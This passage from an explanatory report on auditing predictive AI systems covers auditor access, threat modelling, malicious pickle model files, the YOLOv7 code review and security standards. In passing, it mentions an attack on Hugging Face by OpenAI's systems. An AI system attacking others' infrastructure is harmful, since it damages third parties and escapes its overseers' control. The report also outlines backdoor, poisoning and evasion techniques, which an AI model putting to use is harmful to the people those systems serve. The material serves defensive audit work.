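The first conclusion is hard to dispute. The second depends more on the model, because most of the evidence comes from neural networks that process images or text. If an auditor knows that the fraud score is a logistic regression on three features, and sees precise scores, four well-chosen claims are enough to recover all four parameters, because each claim gives one linear equation. Black-box access to the scores is then almost as good as white-box access. The auditor would still lack the training data, the code and the log, and the four claims would not reveal the hidden exception for 7,312.48,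 because a model with that exception is not purely a logistic regression. For a hospital's X-ray classifier with millions of parameters, white-box access still reveals much more than black-box access. Even then it gives no guarantee, because explaining thoroughly how a large network computes its answers is still an open problem, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access produces concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also shows how the system behaves in practice, provided the developer has not connected the auditor to a different model. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. A sensible auditor would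 ask for both the parameter file and the live service, and check that they give the same answers.

### Trade secrets, theft and patient privacy

Developers have respectable reasons to refuse auditors full access. If the model leaked, a competitor could use it, and an attacker could take their time preparing attacks against it. The model's size also affects how easily it can leak. An auditor could memorise the fraud score's four parameters, but would have to copy a file to take a large network.

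For large models, it helps to keep the model file on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run their own white-box tools on the model without being able to copy it, which they call de facto white-box access. In another version, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs them on the real model and data. Neither arrangement fully protects the model. Sharing a small subset of a network's parameters may be harmless, but certain intermediate results could let a recipient reconstruct the parameters, so someone has to settle disputes over individual requests.

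Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site access is more flexible than a remote interface but costs more. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already accept, can deter leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already run a comparable risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They are less sure that developers could enforce the rules as firmly on visiting auditors as on employees without outside legal backing.

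A cheaper compromise is to have an engineer from the developer supervise each query. This protects the model but shows the developer every test, which a dishonest developer could use to doctor the answers. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains why secure hardware alone does not solve the problem. An enclave, a sealed area inside a computer, stops a cloud provider from reading a customer's data or replacing the customer's program. In an audit, however, both parties have secrets to keep from each other. If they agree on open code, the enclave can run it and reveal only the result. This fails when the developer and the auditor each have to contribute code they refuse to show. Auditors of predictive models can reduce the difficulty by using published attack programs and keeping only their test cases secret.

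Patient privacy is a different kind of objection, because the developer cannot simply waive it on the patients' behalf. An auditor who suspects tampering with a hospital's training data will want to see the records. The hospital could instead give the auditor invented records in the same format for writing the tests, then run the finished tests on the real records itself and release only totals. The auditor would then miss any oddity that the tests were not written to find, such as forty patients with the same handwriting in their scanned notes. Where that risk is serious, it seems better to let the auditor read the real records in a secure room inside the hospital, if the law allows it.

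### Terms for auditors of frontier AI in 2026

Developers and evaluators of language models negotiated many of these points in public during the autumn of 2026. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. It cited that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, which originated much earlier in development.

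In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with tools similar to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared within weeks, freely gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. Their agreement let them disclose this and describe what was missing, so readers know how much of the evidence they cannot check.

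OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and states that its access is not "employee-like". It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which access requests OpenAI declined, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. According to terms Mowshowitz quotes, they may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

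Critics were disappointed because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

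A hospital buying a risk model can draw on less public attention than METR, but it can refuse to buy. It could require its supplier to accept the two most useful of these terms, which let the auditor report every refused request and send an unredacted copy of the report to someone who can act on it.

### Risks that the audit creates

Testing a live system can harm the people whose records it holds. Suppose an auditor files a test claim under a real customer's name and forgets to delete it. The customer, who made one genuine claim last year, now appears to have made two. A new claim of 3,000 then scores 0.57 instead of 0.29, and the insurer investigates an honest person. Test claims also contaminate the training data if the developer later trains the model on them. A separate test copy avoids both problems, but it may differ from the live system in the setting that matters. Where live tests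 are necessary, the auditor should use invented customers, mark every test record and agree on a date for deletion.

Attackers also target the auditor's own computers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that staff had left exposed by mistake, but the attempt failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An auditor of medical models might hold patient records and a list of unrepaired weaknesses on the same laptop.

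The danger grows when many developers use the same firm. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) linked incidents at three competing companies to one supplier of security tests. Accreditation could increase this concentration if only a few laboratories qualify. A commissioner can limit the damage by asking auditors to keep each client's material separate and to delete copies after the retest.

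Uninvited researchers run a legal risk because they lack the written permission that protects a hired auditor. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and a website's terms of use may forbid testing. A group of academics challenged the Act because they wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to check whether algorithms discriminated. In 2020, in Sandvig v. Barr, a federal court in Washington held that breaking a site's terms to do this would not violate the Act. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. A developer can still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own laws. Testing the fraud score is particularly difficult, because a researcher who files false claims to do so may be mistaken for a fraudster.

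Companies can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a public promise not to take legal action against researchers who stay within stated limits. The insurer could allow tests with invented customers, forbid any that lead to a payout, and name a contact for reporting flaws. The promise would cover only the insurer, so a researcher would need a second one from the software company that built the model.

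## What the audit examines, from the data to the running software

Even with full access to a model, an auditor has only a few weeks, and a model in service depends on much more than its parameters. The insurer's fraud score relies on a claims database, a training program, borrowed software libraries, a stored file, a web server and a few employees with special rights. A weakness in any of them can change who gets investigated. The auditor and the commissioner therefore first agree on what to examine, which auditors call scoping. The main result is a threat model, a description of what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker knows and can do.

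### Scoping an audit of the fraud score

Scoping starts with the intended use, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), which advises American healthcare organisations on buying AI, sorts systems into four classes by how much harm a failure could do. Tools that support a human decision are in the medium class if people review the outputs, while fraud detection that denies claims automatically is in the high class. The insurer's score roughly fits the medium class while an investigator decides every flagged claim, although nobody reviews the claims that aren't flagged. If the insurer started refusing claims automatically based on the score, the system would move to the high class even if the formula stayed the same.

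Next, the auditor draws a data flow diagram, which traces each piece of data from where it enters the system to where it ends up. The diagram also marks the points where data from outsiders reaches computers the insurer trusts. For the fraud score, it would show a loop, because an investigator's verdict on a claim today becomes training data next year. The auditor can then list what is worth protecting and who could gain access to it.

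| Step | Result for the fraud score |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Choosing claims for an investigator to check, never refusing them automatically |
| 2. Data flow | Claim form to database to scoring server to investigators, whose verdicts go back into the training data |
| 3. Assets | Correct scores, the parameters and threshold, customers' records, prompt payment of honest claims |
| 4. Attackers | Policyholder: knows the three features, sees only whether the insurer investigates. Claims handler: sees scores, can edit old claims. Supplier's programmer: knows the whole system, can change the software |
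| 5. Ranked threats | (a) Policyholders trim false claims to escape investigation. (b) A programmer replaces the model file. (c) A handler relabels a friend's old claims. (d) A policyholder works out the parameters and sells them |
| 6. Tests | Search for cheap changes that lower a score, compare the model file with the approved version, trace 50 labels back to investigators' files |
| 7. Left out | Threat (d), because the parameters would fetch little, and the insurer's email and payroll systems |

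The ranking is a judgement, and another auditor could reasonably put replacing the model file first, because it would give the attacker control over every claim. We put trimming first because any customer can try it, whereas replacing the file would take a dishonest insider, although each successful trim costs the insurer little. Without the last row, the commissioner might conclude that nobody can steal the model's parameters.

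### Ranking threats by calculation

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to make such rankings less dependent on the auditor's instincts. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about one particular attacker. It covers how easily that attacker could, for example, alter the training data or see the model's output, and how much harm various failures would do. FRAME turns these answers into numbers between 0 and 1 and combines them for each attack on a fixed list:

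likelihood = feasibility × success rate

risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

FRAME calculates feasibility by multiplying the scores for all the conditions an attack needs and rescaling the result, so an attack that needs several unlikely things at once scores low. It takes the success rate from a database of published experiments, giving more weight to those that resemble the system in question. The impact rises with the number and severity of the harms. Suppose trimming a claim has a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.6 and an impact of 0.5. Its likelihood is 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6), and its risk score is 2.4 out of 10 (0.48 × 0.5 × 10).

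FRAME also gives some attacks a score of zero, which removes them from the list. For example, an attack that needs the exact fraud score is removed for a policyholder who learns only whether the insurer investigates, but not for a claims handler, who sees the scores. An auditor would therefore need to complete the questionnaire once for each attacker.

Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems, including a model that decides which product reviews a shopping site displays first. For an attacker posing as a buyer, two forms of evasion ranked highest, with scores of 5.98 and 5.59, while copying the model scored 2.68. The system's owners agreed with the order, and three experts rated the accuracy of the rankings at 9 out of 10 on average across the six systems. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experts saw each ranking before they judged it and the evaluation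 did not include carrying out the attacks. It would be more convincing if the experts had ranked the threats themselves before seeing FRAME's ranking.

The database has limits too. A language model extracted its records from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so the success rate given for an attack on the fraud score might come from attacks on photographs. There is also no question about the number of queries an attack needs. An attack that takes 10,000 test claims can therefore look as feasible as one that takes ten, although the insurer would surely notice the larger one.

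FRAME also seems to update scores incorrectly after a repair. Suppose an attack scores 6 and retraining the model cuts the attack's success rate from 60 to 30 per cent. The score is proportional to the success rate, so it should fall to 3. But the published formula multiplies the old score by the new rate and gives 1.8, which overstates the repair's effect. An auditor can still use FRAME as a checklist and for an initial rough ranking of attacks, but should not treat its decimal scores as measurements.

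### Five ways to collect evidence

After choosing the tests, the auditor gathers evidence through document review, interviews, code review, penetration testing and tests of the model. Each method can give a different answer to the same question. Suppose the insurer's website immediately tells customers whether the insurer will investigate their claim, and the insurer wants to stop them from using the website to probe the model.

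The design documents limit each customer to three claims per week. In an interview, a helpdesk employee mentions that colleagues lift the limit for customers who complain. A code reviewer finds that the program counts claims per account, so a customer who opens a second account gets three more. A penetration tester opens four new accounts and files twelve claims in an afternoon. The auditor then uses those twelve answers to test the model. Because new customers all have the same history, the halving search that found the limit of 4,800 works across the four accounts. It shows that a new customer can claim just under 6,000 without investigation.

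An auditor who read only the documents would have reported that the limit exists. Still, reviewing documents and interviewing people takes little effort and helps the other testers decide where to look. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract clause gives a customer's auditors access to the supplier's staff, systems and documents, and suggests 30 days' notice. A supplier can tidy up a lot in that time, so logs from before the notice deserve more weight than documents written after it.

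### From the old claims to the emergency stop

The auditor checks where each training record came from, who labelled it and who could have changed it since. Tracing a sample of labels back to the original files is slow, but it can reveal labelling errors. In fraud data, for example, someone may have marked every claim that nobody investigated as honest. The model would then learn to treat claims that resemble undetected fraud as honest too.

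Labelling can be difficult even without an attacker. *AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer* (Makhlouf, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that counts tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1. Nearby immune cells can carry it too, so pathologists used an additional stain to check the labels in borderline cases. Before the model could go into a commercial product, its makers had to hand over a written labelling procedure, training records for the people who labelled the images, a description of their version control for the model, and a specification of the final version. An auditor could request the same documents, but should compare them with the code. The paper, for example, gives the number of images the model processed at a time in training as 16 in a table and 8 in the text. The difference may be harmless, but nobody could confidently reproduce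 the training from the paper.

With the data and the training code, an auditor can train the model again and check whether the parameters match. For the fraud score they should match almost exactly. Neural networks are harder to reproduce because training uses random numbers, for instance to order the examples. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, point out that an attacker who controls this order can lower a model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. They found machine-learning software that started its random-number generator from a fixed text or the computer's clock, which makes the numbers easier to predict. A code reviewer should therefore check which generator the training program uses and what sets its starting value.

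Few developers write all their own software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants suppliers to identify every outside model, programming interface and data service they use. The auditor can compare the supplier's list with what is on the server, then look up each component in public registers of known vulnerabilities.

Access rights are often set too broadly because that is easier. *AI Assurance*, an account of an audit by IQT, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, describes a detector of faked videos whose instructions called for read-only access to the stored model. Users who could not set this up might give the detector their own credentials, and a malicious user could then alter the model's parameters. The audit team also recommends fuzzing, which means sending a program many different valid and invalid inputs to see whether it fails. For the fraud score,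 these might include a claim for a negative amount, an empty form and a customer who joined 900 years ago.

Auditors can check logs by doing something in a test copy of the system that should be logged, then looking for the entry. They should also find out who can delete log entries. For updates, auditors need to see who approves a new version and whether staff have ever practised going back to the old one.

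The audit should also test the emergency stop in practice. Somebody must have the authority to switch the model off at any hour, and the insurer must have decided what happens to claims while it is off. If they all go through unchecked, a fraudster has a good reason to trigger the stop.

### Why loading a model file can run a program

Some file formats for stored models contain instructions as well as data. The best known is Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) explains that some of those steps can call any Python code. An attacker can add a step that sends the user's passwords to another computer before the file rebuilds the genuine model. The model's predictions stay correct, so accuracy tests would not expose the theft.

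Safer formats such as safetensors store a model's numbers without executable code, but pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of trained models, for about two years and predicted that pickle would remain a risk there for several more years. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites figures showing that monthly downloads from collections containing pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

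Hugging Face runs several scanners that warn users about suspicious files. *DITTO* (2026) reports their results for 8,859 files from recent, popular collections: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A hospital that refused every file with a warning would lose about a third of the files, most of which may be harmless. *PickleBall* also describes a model whose function calls the scanners missed, so a file rated "safe" may still be dangerous.

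An auditor should therefore open an unfamiliar model file only on an isolated computer, and ask the developer to convert it to a safer format. A safer format does not prevent somebody from changing the model's parameters. If somebody changed the first parameter of the fraud score from −3 to −5, the claim of 6,000 in the running example would score 0.20 instead of 0.65 and pass without investigation. If the developer records a digital fingerprint of the approved file, the auditor can detect such a change by comparing that fingerprint with the one for the file in use.

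### The YOLOv7 audit

YOLOv7 is an object detector, a program that finds and labels things such as cars and pedestrians in images. It began as academic work, but companies have built it into products. Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) examined it for Trail of Bits, a New York security company, in *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*. Nobody at YOLOv7 had commissioned them, but they could read all of the source code because it is public.

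Two consultants built the threat model between 30 May and 2 June 2023. They read the academic papers and the documentation, diagrammed how data flows from the internet to the server that runs the finished model, and listed six kinds of attacker, including users who submit images and contributors who slip malicious code into the project. In one scenario, the web address of a site that supplies training images expires, and an attacker buys the address and serves altered images. Two other consultants reviewed the code from 7 to 16 June, concentrating on the parts highlighted in the threat model. They read the code and ran Semgrep and CodeQL, which search code for known dangerous patterns.

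| Severity | Findings | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | Unsafe system commands (two findings), pickle files, and configuration files and pretrained models whose contents YOLOv7 may run as code |
| Medium | 2 | Malformed images that can stop the server, and a converted model that behaves differently from the original |
| Low | 4 | Unencrypted downloads, a weak check on where a video comes from, unchecked compressed files, and a crash on invalid image sizes |
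| Informational | 1 | No tests of the software's individual parts |

One such flaw is in how YOLOv7 handles configuration files. It reads the design of its neural network from a text file and passes parts of the text to a Python function that executes whatever it receives. People often download these files from strangers, and anyone who hides a command in one can run it on the user's computer.

Crighton and colleagues rated each finding's severity separately from how difficult it was to exploit. Eleven of the twelve findings were rated highly difficult, and only the crash on invalid image sizes was easy. Someone who commissioned the audit and saw only one of the two ratings might overreact or overlook a serious flaw. The difficulty also depends on the user. Getting a malicious model file onto a careful company's server is hard, but it is easier to reach the researchers who try out several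 strangers' models in a week.

For most findings, the reviewers recommended a quick fix and a lasting one. For pickle files, the quick fix was to use a restricted loading mode and a scanner, and the lasting one was to switch to a different format. The reviewers also recommended writing software tests, removing functions that can run arbitrary commands, encrypting connections and keeping outside libraries up to date. They concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles.

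Trail of Bits had invited the maintainers to take part before the review began, told them of its findings on 10 July, and formally notified them on 26 July that it would publish on 21 August. It never received an answer, and the problems were still unfixed on 15 November. That day it filed them publicly with the project, proposed a replacement for the code that reads configuration files, and advised companies not to let their users supply model, data or configuration files. PyTorch, the software library YOLOv7 runs on, made restricted loading its default in January 2025, though a program can still switch it off. A hospital that commissions an audit has more leverage than Trail of Bits had, because it can withhold payment until the developer replies.

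### Why most findings concern ordinary software

Eleven of the twelve findings are weaknesses that could occur in any software, such as a payroll program. Only the finding about the converted model depends on how neural networks work. The reviewers confirmed it by generating an input for which the original and converted models gave different outputs, and warned that an attacker could hide a backdoor that appears only after conversion.

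One reason is that a model is usually a small part of the system around it. Another is that researchers write code to run an experiment, often on files they made themselves, and have little reason to defend it against strangers. An audit of popular open-source AI projects, published by Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, likewise found that some lacked basic security practices.

An audit's findings also depend on its method. The YOLOv7 reviewers examined code and did not try to fool the detector with altered images, so the absence of evasion attacks from their findings is not evidence that YOLOv7 resists them. FRAME's list covers only attacks on models, so it would not rank an unsafe system command. A commissioner who pays for only one of these approaches should know which risks it leaves out.

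If money is short, it seems sensible to start with the ordinary software flaws. Their repairs are well understood, and an attacker who can run commands on the insurer's server could let almost every claim through by changing the threshold to 0.99, without studying the fraud score.

### The Swiss guide and the life cycle

The YOLOv7 review covered one version of one program. A model in service changes whenever somebody retrains it, and the people around it change too. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide*, issued in May 2026 for audits of the federal administration, therefore groups its questions into planning, development and operation phases. It covers 13 risk areas under the headings of trustworthiness, cost-effectiveness and competencies. Security is one of the 13, and others include fairness, data protection and strategy.

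In the planning phase, auditors check whether anyone has set security requirements and analysed threats, including misuse. In development, they check how well the organisation protects the training data and the model from tampering, and whether it has tested the algorithm for known vulnerabilities. The Swiss Federal Audit Office emphasises security during operation most, because methods of attack keep changing. The operation phase includes retiring the system, which auditors easily forget. If the insurer replaced its fraud score but left the old server running, a fraudster could practise on it unnoticed.

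Auditors may set aside any of the 13 areas that carry low risk, but they must record the choice and their reasons in the audit plan. The guide also treats fraudulent use as a security matter, so it covers the abuses that NIST's taxonomy for predictive models omits. Its weakness is that an organisation could answer many of the questions with paperwork. Auditors learn whether somebody tested the algorithm, but the guide does not specify which attacks to try or what result would be good enough. They would have to get those details from another source, such as a law or controls like those NIST has drafted.

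The guide's running example, a model that helps to select job applicants, shows why auditors need to compare the phases. The plan requires the model to pre-select at least 90 per cent of applications correctly. In development it reaches an accuracy of 85 per cent, and in operation an alarm goes off if accuracy falls below 80. The three figures may not measure the same thing, but an auditor should find out who accepted the drop from 90 to 85. An attacker could also turn four correct decisions in every hundred into wrong ones without setting off this alarm, because accuracy would fall only from 85 to 81 per cent.

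## The requirements a model is judged against

Suppose an auditor files 100 false claims in a test copy of the fraud score, and 12 of them pass without investigation. The auditor can report that number, but can't call it a pass or a failure unless somebody decided in advance how many would be too many. Without that limit, the developer and the insurer can disagree about whether 12 is a good result, and the auditor can only offer an opinion. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) similarly says that nobody can issue security certificates for AI until qualified auditors have reliable test criteria, methods and tools.

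### Doing a test and passing it

A process criterion requires people to do something, such as "the developer tests the model for evasion before each release". An outcome criterion limits the result, such as "at most 5 per cent of the false claims in the test may pass". If 12 of 100 false claims pass, the model fails the outcome criterion, but the developer still meets the process criterion just by running the test.

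*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance aid from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns part of the EU's AI Act into yes-or-no checks. One check is whether somebody has completed and recorded tests of the system under difficult conditions, so a developer could truthfully answer yes even if the model did badly in every test.

Process criteria are still useful because an auditor can check many of them from documents, they apply equally to a fraud score and an X-ray classifier, and they don't need rewriting whenever a new attack appears. An outcome criterion measures protection more directly, but only against the attacks it names, and a developer who knows the test can prepare for it. An outcome criterion must also specify what the attacker can do, because "at most 5 per cent" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how far a claimant may alter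 a claim and how many attempts the tester gets. A commissioner will usually want both a number that the model must meet and a duty to look for attacks that the number doesn't cover.

### NIST's outline for predictive models

NIST's January 2026 outline has two use cases. In the first, predictive maintenance, a model reads sensor data from machines, predicts failures and automatically orders repairs. The organisation then updates the model based on which repairs were needed. In the second, a model scans job applicants' CVs, predicts who would succeed and does the initial screening. The organisation updates this model after interviews and hires.

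The two cases need different tests. An attacker who wants to hide a failing pump usually needs access to a sensor or the stored readings, whereas anyone can send in a CV. Both models learn from the results of their own decisions, so an attacker who influences those results may influence the next version of the model.

NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its system as "moderate impact", meaning that a security failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and that it already has the standard controls for that level. The outline only adds to or adapts those controls, so an auditor who used it as a complete list would miss many of them. A large federal agency may well have the standard controls in place, but a small hospital may not, and NIST has asked reviewers whether the assumption is reasonable.

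| Control | What the outline provides | What an auditor of the CV model would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Developers keep their understanding of threats up to date from development to deployment, and track vulnerabilities in the model, data and tools | Which attackers to include, and who reviews the result |
| Penetration testing | The control's name | Whether testers attack the model as well as the servers |
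| Input validation | The control's name | Which file types, lengths and hidden text to reject |
| Differential privacy | The control's name | How strong the protection must be |

A requirement that a model use differential privacy needs to specify how strong the protection must be. The method adds random noise to a calculation so that no single person's record affects the result much. Including or removing one record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 148 when ε is 5. A developer using either value could tell an auditor that the model uses differential privacy, but only the lower value gives much of a guarantee to the people whose records were used.

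The outline also allows for outcome criteria. Under a control on quality metrics, organisations can set benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and NIST expects them not to deploy a model that misses its benchmarks. However, the organisation chooses the benchmarks, so a careless employer could set one that allows 60 per cent of attacks to succeed and still comply. NIST could hardly choose one figure for both models that deal with pumps and models that assess job applicants, so the auditor should ask who chose the figure, why, and whether they chose it before seeing the test results. The timing of vulnerability scans is easier to check. NIST proposes them at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

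None of this is final. The public draft was still overdue in October 2026, and NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 only if it had the resources. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency renamed the project on 20 October but did not change its earlier documents. An audit contract that cites the outline should therefore give the outline's original title and date.

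### Germany's catalogue for banks and insurers

BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) goes further in linking requirements to tests. It suggests methods and tools for testing both the system and its documents, and describes a process for applying them. BSI published it in English because it is meant for banks and insurers throughout the EU. It helps them apply the AI Act but is not itself law.

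The catalogue contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security, data quality, fairness and governance, according to the consultancy d-fine's summary, *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools, and references to laws and standards. These supply much of the detail missing from the Swiss audit guide. If last year's and this year's auditors use the same method to test the fraud score, the insurer can compare their results.

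In conference slides, BSI (2023) described AI systems as hard to audit because they have a huge number of possible inputs, are opaque and depend on their training data. It concluded that auditors must consider the whole life cycle and the particular use. Because uses differ, it would make little sense for any catalogue to set the same permitted rate of successful attacks for a fraud score and a trading model. The insurer and the auditor should therefore write their own limit into the audit plan.

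Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, wants similar tests. *Europe’s AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*, in the trade publication QA Financial, reports that BaFin pointed to the need for simulated poisoning and evasion attacks and for penetration tests that look for AI-specific weaknesses.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules for predictive models apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. The provider, who develops the system or has it developed and markets it under their own name, must state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

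The article's fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The paragraph sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, but the Act does not specify how to measure that level. A bank should therefore check which attacks the provider tested against before relying on the stated level.

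The paragraph refers to "unauthorised third parties". The manager who lowers the fraud threshold to earn a bonus has authority to change it, so the paragraph would not obviously apply to that change even if the system were high-risk. The Act deals with foreseeable misuse in its rules on risk management, and an auditor concerned about abuse should take criteria from those rules as well.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an attacker causes them, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The AI Act separates errors and faults from attacks, which it puts under cybersecurity. A supplier's "robustness report" may therefore cover blurred X-rays and missing values but not deliberate manipulation.

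### The draft European standard

European lawmakers left it to technical standards to explain what "appropriate" means in practice. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirement. The standard covering attacks is to be prEN 18282, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have published in draft as *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

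The draft requires providers to identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then choose measures and test them. Its chapter on testing covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red teaming, and has a separate clause on what testers should assume the attacker knows. CEN and CENELEC say it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with two other kinds of testing and the start of the next chapter, which leaves very little space for numerical limits on every type of attack and system.

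Providers may also substitute other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but auditors then have the difficult job of judging whether the justifications are sound. The draft standard, prEN 18282, leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which other standards cover, so an audit based on it alone would have missed most of the YOLOv7 findings.

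The draft standard, prEN 18282, went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026. Readers of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), had until 15 July to respond. A Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité, recent enough to include a standard published in October, still shows the draft as under development. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that standards for the AI Act could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. They would address the comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out. Even after a standard is published, the European Commission will check it against the AI Act before publishing the reference that gives it legal effect (European Commission, *General FAQ*). On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked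 the Commission for more openness about how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The standards organisations had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk rules, which it did in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Rules for stand-alone systems such as credit scores now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, providers of credit scores will have less than eleven months to apply it, and the Commission's review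 will take up part of that time.

### Who has to bring in an outside assessor

The AI Act lets many providers of high-risk systems assess those systems themselves before putting them on the market, so it does not require an independent audit of every one.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for individuals | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Screening of job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
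| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications from the Commission; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray classifier that needs outside approval as a medical device | An outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| The insurer's fraud score | Nobody under these rules, because it is probably not high-risk | Not applicable |

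The fraud score is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because the entry on credit scoring excludes financial fraud detection and the entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. Medical software counts as high-risk only if medical device law already requires an outside assessment, so the Act adds requirements to that existing assessment.

Lawmakers justified self-assessment partly by outside certifiers' limited experience with stand-alone AI systems, and described the restriction on outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. This leaves a serious gap for security audits, because a bank that builds its own credit model can choose the attacks, run the tests and approve the results without an outsider. Anyone commissioning an audit who wants it to be independent has to arrange that by contract.

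The standards are delayed. If no harmonised standard or common specification exists when the rules begin to apply, providers of face recognition systems cannot assess their own systems and must go to an outside body, or to a public authority for systems used by the police.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews security evidence before it allows many medical devices onto the market. Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the software components. In June 2025 the FDA finalised an update to its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which sets out the tests it expects. These include tests of the device's security requirements, its defences against known threats and its handling of malformed inputs, as well as code analysis, vulnerability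 scans and penetration tests.

A penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and their independence from the people who designed the device, along with the scope, length, methods and results of the test. The FDA warns that some cases may need a third-party tester. If a third party did the work, the manufacturer should submit the original report, which makes it harder to hide an awkward result in a summary. The manufacturer should also submit its own assessment of the findings and its reasons for leaving any of them unfixed.

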